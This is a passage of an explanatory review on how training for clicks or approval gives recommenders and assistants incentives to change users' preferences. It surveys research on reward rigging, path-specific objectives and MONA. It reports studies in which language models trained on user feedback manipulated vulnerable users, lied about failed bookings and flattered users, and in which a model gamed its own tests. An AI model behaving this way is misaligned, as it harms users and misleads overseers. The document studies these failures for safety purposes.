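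Qiu and colleagues also looked for traces of the loop in a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and lastingly after the release of new GPT versions. The timing fits the hypothesis, but nobody assigned the versions at random, and a new version may also change what people use the system for. Someone who starts asking for more help with spreadsheets will mention fewer concepts without having narrower beliefs. The result is therefore mostly evidence about how people use ChatGPT. To test for lock-in of beliefs or values, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly outside the chat and compare them with people whose assistant had not been retrained on its users' messages.

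## When training rewards a system for changing people

A recommender can change people by accident. Suppose Maya's service starts with a wrong guess, shows her westerns for a year and leaves her fond of them. Nothing in its training favored that outcome, and the same model would have made the same recommendations to someone whose tastes never changed. Now suppose the company trains fifty versions of the service and keeps the five whose users click most over the year. Some of the five may have predicted tastes well, while others may have shifted their users' tastes toward films that are easy to recommend. If so, the company has selected for influence without intending to, and the click totals don't show which versions succeeded because of it.

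Selection makes the validation problem worse because it favors any influence on people that raises the score, whereas accidental influence pulls them toward whatever the model predicted first. A stronger training method will produce more of the influence that raises the score.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that does best on it makes people's preferences develop differently than they would under a system that does nothing. They deliberately include some accidental changes, because they doubt that such side effects are reliably harmless. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behavior would create an influence incentive if random recommendations happened to change people's preferences.

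### Making the data easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. The change can be welcome, such as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the predicted crash. It is a problem when the designers wanted better predictions but the system changed the data instead. Whether that happens depends partly on the training method. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when it exists in the data but the training method does not respond to it.

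To find out which methods keep the incentive hidden, they built a tiny prediction problem that they call a unit test. At each step $t$ the learner predicts two random numbers and pays a penalty equal to the squared error:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ s_t\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 1)$$

Each number comes from a bell curve with an average of zero, and the second figure in each bracket is the variance. The best prediction for both is therefore 0. The switch $s_t$ equals either 0 or 1. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the switch is set to 0 at the next step, which makes $y_1$ exactly zero and therefore perfectly predictable. Otherwise the switch is set to 1.

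If $\sigma^2 = 1$, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an expected penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has a higher penalty on that number, about 1.25, but from the second step on its penalty on $y_1$ is 0. Its total therefore falls to about 1.25, even though it has become worse at the only prediction that still takes skill.

Ordinary training passed this test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the current step, where 0.5 is a worse guess than 0. Krueger and colleagues then kept the penalty and the prediction problem the same but added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, training often failed the test. Learners that had drifted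 above 0.5 had lower errors when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

A second test shows that an outer loop isn't always needed. An agent plays a game against its own previous move, choosing each time to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is the failure, because it gives up reward now to improve the next step. Yet in three of five runs, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, settled into cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so its cooperative moves usually followed earlier cooperative ones, and its estimate of the value of cooperating included rewards that the earlier moves had produced. Setting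 a system to count only immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to ignore later effects.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Each learner moves on before it can benefit from its own influence, and another learner gets the benefit instead. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the ordinary level, although agents in one small population whose members were frequently compared still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

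The remedy did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, in which seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, those trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Among less accurate recommenders, those trained with the outer loop had changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could use the incentive.

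Many companies have an outer loop without calling it one. When engineers run several versions of a recommender on live users and keep the one with the best monthly figures, they are doing by hand roughly what population-based training does automatically.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that companies don't usually build recommenders with population-based training. They studied reinforcement learning, which several large platforms had begun to use and which is designed to count future clicks. They use *user tampering* to mean that a recommender changes a user's opinions as part of a plan to earn more engagement later. The reward function still gives one point per click, but the recommender has changed how often the user clicks.

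They distinguish between tampering being possible and tampering occurring. Tampering is *learnable* if a recommendation can affect the user's opinions and the changed opinions can raise later rewards. A trained system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make under the same training if recommendations didn't affect opinions.

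In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Every user has a probability of clicking on each type of article. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 40 percent for left-wing articles and 10 percent for the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that an article from the opposing side makes users more partisan, so a right-wing article raises a left-wing user's later probability of clicking on left-wing ones. No probability can rise above 75 percent.

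They trained a recommender with Q-learning on five kinds of user and then ran it 10,000 times on each. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it recommended left-wing articles to the users, who had by then become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, and mostly recommended what they had liked from the start. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training data.

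Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks on average from the strong left user. Suppose, for illustration, that showing her ten right-wing articles first is enough to raise her chance of clicking a left-wing article to the 75 percent limit. Those ten would get one click and the next twenty, all left-wing, would get 15, for a total of about 16. In a session of fewer than 19 articles, this detour would get fewer clicks than showing only left-wing articles.

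A recommender could score well without tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. The rule earned similar totals, yet repeated training runs converged on the tampering policy. Training compares totals, so even a small advantage can decide which policy it produces, and the objective includes no penalty for how a policy earned that advantage.

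The weakest part of the simulation is its assumption that opposing articles make people more polarized. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from field research in which people who saw a lot of opposing content became more polarized. But Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, in which people also saw more opposing posts, detected no such effect. The simulation is still good evidence that a learner will exploit an effect like this if it exists, though it is poor evidence that opposing articles polarize people.

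### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll and colleagues offer a more general way to analyze such cases. The usual model behind reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process* adds the person's "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can now change both the outside world and the person:

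$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next combination. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another.

Someone now has to decide which $\theta$ does the evaluating. A recommender trained to maximize clicks settles the matter by default, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Over a *horizon* of $H$ steps, meaning the stretch of future that training takes into account, the system maximizes

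$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and it is one of eight candidate objectives that they compare.

Their story of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows what it can lead to. While Bob is his original self, the system earns 10 for each step in which it leaves him alone and −100 for a step in which it shows him conspiracy material. That step also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then earns 100 for each further step in which it shows him such material. If it stops, it earns −100 for that step and Bob goes back to his original self.

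| Horizon | Leave Bob alone throughout | Influence him throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, because the original Bob's objection counts once, while the changed Bob's approval counts at every later step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, one action permanently moves her from the original to the changed one, and nothing is random. Suppose some policy can earn a long-run average reward per step from the changed person, by her new standards, that is higher by some fixed margin than any policy can earn without ever changing her, by her original standards. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every best policy changes her.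 Any reward lost by changing her is lost only once, while the margin accumulates, so even a very large loss only lengthens the horizon needed. Bob falls just outside this class because he recovers when the system stops.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the real-time reward's numbers are right, adding them up makes sense only if a point of the original Bob's disapproval is worth the same as a point of the changed Bob's approval, which philosophers and economists dispute. The total therefore doesn't establish that influencing Bob is for the best. Letting the original Bob raise his objection to match a longer horizon wouldn't help, because the changed Bob could raise his approval in response, and the two could keep raising their scores forever.

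### How the horizon matters

Influencing people can earn a system more reward over a long horizon, so the obvious precaution is to train it with a short one. A system that needs six steps to change someone can't do it in five-step training episodes, so it never learns the method. Influence that lowers reward at first may also not have time to make up the loss, as with Bob at a horizon of two or the political recommender in a session of fewer than 19 articles.

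But a short horizon can also leave out the later losses that influence causes. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a click today and leaves the user disillusioned with the service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user is worth 2 points when shown a news article and 3 when shown clickbait, but that after any clickbait she trusts the service less and is worth only 1 point per step whatever it shows her. Over one step, clickbait scores 3 and news scores 2. Over ten steps, showing only clickbait scores 12 and showing only news scores 20. A system with a fixed end date could score 21 by showing news nine times and clickbait at the last step. A system that plans ten steps ahead again at every step never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing news.

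Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. They warn that the same change could make other kinds of influence worthwhile for the system, such as encouraging habits that resemble addiction. It was still an open question when they wrote whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies. No general rule connects horizon and influence, and they construct an artificial case in which influence is worthwhile exactly when the horizon is odd.

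For a longer horizon to help, the long-run harm must also reduce the reward. Clickbait eventually loses clicks, so a system that optimizes over a longer horizon will avoid it. Bob's conversion never reduces clicks, so a longer horizon wouldn't discourage it.

### Assistants trained on approval

Companies that train assistants on human feedback usually collect a person's judgment after the answer is complete, when the answer may already have influenced that person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this resembles scoring the whole interaction by the standards the person has at the end. With Bob's numbers, influence then scores higher, 100 to 10, even at a horizon of one step, because only the changed Bob rates it, so shortening the horizon doesn't prevent this.

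People raised this concern before there was evidence for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argued that, without constraints, training on approval probably gives language models an incentive to win approval by any available means. Its examples were an authoritative tone that leads people to approve wrong answers and emojis that play on their emotions.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all their settings. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

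The researchers then made the test more realistic by limiting the vulnerable users to 2 percent of the population. The model learned to recognize them from personality cues and gave them harmful answers, while treating everyone else appropriately. Averaging over all users would mostly hide this behavior. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training, or using a second model to filter the training data, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

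In most of these results, the model exploits a weakness the user already has, but one setting comes closer to changing a person. The simulated user was undecided about doing something harmful. If she did it, she had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, but it has the same structure as Bob's case, because the ratings come from someone the system has already influenced.

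None of this required the model to start with a plan. Williams and colleagues let the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. Some of that reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified the rewarded answer as the right one.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

Part of this problem has occurred in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

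The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits the clickbait pattern, in which an answer gets approval immediately and the harms appear later.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found the model slightly "off" before release, but users in a live comparison rated it well, and the company decided to launch based on those ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then relied on more immediate approval to test it. This validation was circular because the people giving the ratings had just read the flattering answers.

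In this episode, a few days of live use revealed a fault that favorable user ratings had hidden. The episode does not show that ChatGPT changed what anyone wanted, because people may have enjoyed agreement all along.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

More systematic evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model classified the conversations, and over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

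Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software. In a typical case, the user asked the assistant to confirm a belief, the assistant did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Other users asked the assistant to judge a partner's character or to give them the exact words to send, and appeared to adopt its answers.

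The ratings came from a separate set of over 500,000 interactions in which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have judged or acted against their own values. Many transcripts in the second group contained expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Approval therefore dropped mainly when users had noticed the harm. Users who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain, so an engineer who checked the assistant against their ratings would count those conversations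 as successes.

These comparisons are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek reassurance may also give high ratings regardless of the answer. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to an assistant in both the short and the long run.

Higher ratings also don't prove that training makes the problem worse, since companies don't train on raw ratings alone. To examine this, the team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected answers with a preference model, a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. It didn't increase the share as much as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably reduce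 it either.

In the rating data, conversations with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward personal subjects can't explain all of it. Newer Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and the users who gave feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

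### Whether the simulations assume their conclusion

A skeptic can object that the influence found in every simulation here was built into it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that users in their news environment change "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing effect into their simulated users, and Williams and colleagues instructed a language model to reward bad answers. A 2022 simulation of preference shifts, which Carroll also worked on, is open to the same objection. It is unsurprising that an optimizer changes simulated people when a programmer has made them easy to change and rewarded the change.

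The objection is right that no simulation can establish how often such influence occurs, but it is less damaging to what the studies set out to test. Krueger and colleagues held the environment fixed and varied only the training method, so the environment alone can't explain why systems trained with one method used the incentive and those trained with another didn't. Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that an objective can fail, and one clear case is enough to show that. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users who reward harmful answers. They expect such a minority because some people like to hear that they are right, and many rate an answer before its consequences arrive or without seeing what the assistant did.

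Evidence from real people supports parts of the chain. The experiments on X and the persuasion trials found that feeds and assistants can change some attitudes, and Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that users reward some conversations that mislead them. But a system has an incentive to influence people only if changed people yield more reward than unchanged ones, and they may not. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, people's feelings toward the other party changed without a detectable change in engagement. Training on engagement would not have rewarded a system for that change in feeling, though the system could still have caused it by accident.

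None of these studies shows a deployed system learning to change what its users want because doing so increases its reward. Showing this would be hard because, by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, it requires comparing the trained system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. A programmer can make that comparison in a simulation by switching the effect off and training again, but a company can't stop recommendations from affecting its users' opinions.

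## Reward learning that the system cannot steer

A company can still look for an objective under which the system gains nothing by changing people. One way is to protect the step in which the system learns its reward, so that no action can push the learned reward toward one that is easier to satisfy. Another is to change how the system adds up the benefits of an action, so that it gets no credit for clicks that come from changing the person.

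In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study how to prevent a system from steering its own reward learning. "Online" means that the system pursues its reward while still learning what the reward is. People's answers give the system evidence about the reward, but the system also has an incentive to influence those answers, because some lead to a reward that is easier to earn.

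### The child who asks a parent

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child will earn 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can exploit this depends on what they believe about the parents beforehand.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of learning process |
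|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it always works this way, so that

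$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is the complete history of what the system did and observed, and $\mu$ is one way the outside world might be. $P(R \mid \mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is the right reward function in world $\mu$, and it does not depend on the system's actions. Those actions can change only $P(\mu \mid h)$, the system's beliefs about which world it is in.

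If the child knows that the parents disagree, there is nothing to learn, and the child picks a career by picking whom to ask. Such a process is *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function that it will learn is, on average, the same whatever the system does. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar{R}(h)$$

must not depend on the policy $\pi$, either at the start or from any later point on. $\bar{R}(h)$ is the average of the reward functions that are still possible after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. When each answer is a coin toss, the sum is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward, whichever parent the child asks. When the child knows that the parents disagree, it is all banker or all doctor.

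*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, compares this to a tossed coin that nobody has seen yet. Looking at the coin will make the system certain of the result, but deciding to look doesn't change the 50 percent chance of heads. Turning the coin to heads by hand also makes the system certain, but it raises that chance to 100 percent.

Two separate coin tosses pass this test but are not uninfluenceable. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother treats banking as certainly right, so it must be right in every world where she would say so, including this one. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father must conclude that medicine is right in this world. No fixed assignment of rewards to worlds can fit both conclusions.

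Riggable processes can also make a system accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point. Asking the father then scores higher whether the child becomes a banker (10 points instead of 9) or a doctor (1 instead of 0). The child still asks the mother, because she will say banker, which gives 9 points, while the father will say doctor, which gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss.

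### Reversing a reward without rigging it

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a computer plays chess as white or black, and the computer earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it earns the point if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, there is a 50 percent chance that the point will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to press the switch and lose. The definition averages over both results of the toss, and that average stays the same even though the switch assigns the reward to the wrong side in each case.

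Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. For the child with two coin tosses, the counterpart gives 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker". It swaps the two rewards if both would say "doctor", and gives half of each if they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father's answer is still a coin toss, so the two remaining possibilities average to exactly the banker reward.

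The theorem also applies to the chess player, which therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart whose best policy is also to lose on purpose. The counterpart's reward depends only on facts outside its control, but it assigns rewards to those facts in a way no designer would want. Being uninfluenceable therefore prevents the system from steering the answer, but doesn't ensure that the answer is sensible.

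### Asking what people would have said

Any learning process can become uninfluenceable if it refers to what would have happened without the system. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling a system to maximize whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the system can't change. If someone will write the reward an hour from now, the system can write its own first. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written an hour from now had nobody switched the system on, the system can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

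In general, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and gives each possible world the reward that this policy would have led to:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

For Maya, the default might be a service that recommends films at random, and the reward would come from the ratings she would have given if she had used that service.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother. Money for a banker lies to the north, and a stethoscope for a doctor lies to the south. The agent loses 0.1 points each turn, and until it asks a parent, it gives the two careers equal weight. A standard agent accepts the first answer it hears. A counterfactual agent uses the answer that the default policy would have produced. That policy walks to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career.

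| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two separate coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
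| They agree, on a coin toss | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was sure to say "banker", the standard agent wasted four turns hearing an answer it could already predict. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", it avoided asking because either answer would have lowered its score. In that case, and again with two coin tosses, the standard agent's own score was higher than the counterfactual agent's, but its reward measured by the mother's answer was lower, so engineers who compared the agents' own scores would have chosen the wrong agent.

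A rule that sounds careful can also make a system refuse to ask. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a system that must find out which of two guards tells the truth. It accepts the truthful guard's answer once it is 99 percent sure which guard that is. If it is 98 percent sure and expects an inconvenient answer, its best policy is to stop investigating so that it never reaches 99 percent.

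The counterfactual agent does well partly because the experiment defines the correct career by the default policy. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one whenever the parents disagreed. The designer also has to specify in advance what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a drawback because one reason to keep people involved in reward learning is that they can correct mistakes as they appear.

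### A fixed reward can still favor manipulation

A system that can't change its reward function can still have an incentive to manipulate the person it learns from. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, describes a system that earns reward when its human teacher smiles. The system can't change this rule, so its learning process is unriggable, but it could earn more reward by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

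A recommender that earns one point per click has a reward that never changes, so it trivially meets the definition of uninfluenceable. Yet the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation still polarized its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that the user is part of the environment that produces the clicks, not part of the reward function. Several remedies for tampering with a reward function assume that the person's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next. That assumption fails for a recommender because it can learn only from clicks, which depend on those preferences.

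Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" in a stronger sense, to mean that no policy can change how a person's preferences develop. This condition would remove the problem, but it depends on people, so a designer can't make it true.

### Cutting the path through a person's preferences

A *path-specific objective* counts the benefits that an action brings by some routes and ignores those it brings by others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes using one for what it calls *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and where deliberate influence can easily do harm. For example, a designer who treats political beliefs as delicate doesn't have to decide which beliefs a system should encourage.

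The method starts from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Maya's case, arrows run from tonight's recommendation to her clicks, her loyalty to the service and her preferences, and from her loyalty and preferences to her later clicks. A system can have an incentive to control her preferences only if a path leads from its action, through her preferences, to its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cut every arrow by which the recommendation could reach her preferences, including the indirect route through loyalty, and keep the others.

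The calculation still needs some preferences to work with, so it uses those that Maya would have had after a default action $\bar{a}$. Write $U$ for the total reward and $Z_a$ for the preferences that would follow from action $a$. An ordinary system chooses $a$ to maximize the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$, while a path-specific one maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\,\right]$$

It can still gain by recommending films that Maya already likes, and by giving her good reasons to come back.

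The cut changes the result for the strong left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. In the earlier illustration, starting with ten right-wing articles polarized her and raised her total from about 12 clicks to 16. When the calculation holds her preferences at their starting values, the same sequence yields only 9 clicks, so the system would show her left-wing articles throughout.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to supply the missing preferences. The simplest is to assume that they stay the same. Another is to apply a rule for how they normally change, and the most principled is to simulate how they would develop under a trusted default policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to treating preferences as fixed, because if a user becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, a system with an outdated model of her will keep showing her very little political content.

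The same framework covers several earlier proposals, including counterfactual reward learning and, approximately, context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues tested. *Human Control* (2023) describes another, in which a system prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested what the objective prevents in a small game where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the person's position as the delicate state takes the long path. But when they made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short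 path.

They consider this desirable because an agent should respond to changes it didn't aim for. For a recommender, though, each new decision then starts from Maya's current tastes, including any change the service has already caused.

Their other experiment reused Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with users' interests as the delicate state and their loyalty as a legitimate target. All three ways of supplying the missing preferences slowed the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

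The drift continued because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster, even without an incentive to do so, because it showed each user more of the same topic.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard proving stability as an open problem. In their example, a user's favorite articles would also radicalize her. A system with no incentive to radicalize her would still show her those articles, because she would click on them. This case can still count as an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition.

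### When another variable carries the same information

The cut can also fail to do what it is meant to do. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a mobile game chooses a stronger opponent for each new player and arms that opponent with either a sword or a more expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but a player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To prevent this, the designers cut the path through the player's ranking of the weapons.

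Losing to the mace also teaches the player how to use one. The system has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use the mace but without overrating it, and the data contain no such player. A model that attributes the extra purchases to the changed ranking fits the data as well as one that attributes them to the new skill. The cut works under the first model, but under the second the system keeps choosing the opponent with the mace, as it would without the cut.

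A large data set might contain a few exceptions, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on that artist's behavior. A film service would have the same problem if viewers who came to like westerns always learned more about them at the same time.

### Teaching and informing

Cutting the path through someone's mind blocks good influence as well as bad. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on two small games. In one, a weak player could avoid an attack by pretending to be strong, and cutting the path from its move to the attacker's decision made it play honestly. In the other, the agent could earn points only by telling a partner which of three numbers to bet on, so it learned nothing when the path was cut.

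A more selective method worked in both games. It checked each new policy for deception and kept the old policy if the new one failed. But the method required a formal definition of deception, a safe policy to start from, and a check of every possible situation, which may not be feasible outside a tiny game.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a related objection about future systems with general, humanlike intelligence. True information can change what a person wants, so comparing her wants with what they would be if the system did nothing counts honest advice as influence. He also doubts that a system could explain a surprising idea well if it were indifferent to what the listener ended up believing. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying to clear up the confusion. The objection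 matters more for an assistant that people ask for advice than for a film service, which can do its job without teaching anyone anything.

### Approval in place of outcomes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried a simpler method on language models, which doesn't require modeling anyone's preferences. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), training uses only the reward for the current step, so an action can't gain credit by setting up later rewards. To keep the system from becoming shortsighted, an overseer adds points for actions that seem likely to be useful in the long run, but must judge them without seeing how they turn out. A theorem in the paper shows that under these conditions the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

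In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then earned points for writing code that passed them. The researchers had instructed it to start out as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. It scored well in training, but its code did badly on the researchers' better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers'. Its training gave it no credit at the test-writing step for making the tests easier to pass later.

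The protection disappeared in another experiment, where approval depended on results. The researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the outcome, and the trained model soon learned to exploit this. MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step, so an assistant could still learn to flatter the person whose approval it receives. A system rewarded only for plans that look good to an overseer won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

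*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) names recommenders as a suitable application, because changing a user's preferences takes many steps. It argues that the main difficulty would be building an approval signal that reflects "genuine user value" instead of engagement. Reward learning was supposed to estimate that same value, so an overseer who relied on past clicks would again be inferring it from behavior that the recommender had shaped.

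### Where the causal model gets its data

A path-specific objective needs a model of what people would have wanted after a different action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt could calculate this because they had written the simulated users themselves. They point out that, for real people, experiments can't identify most path-specific effects that extend over more than one step, even with unlimited data.

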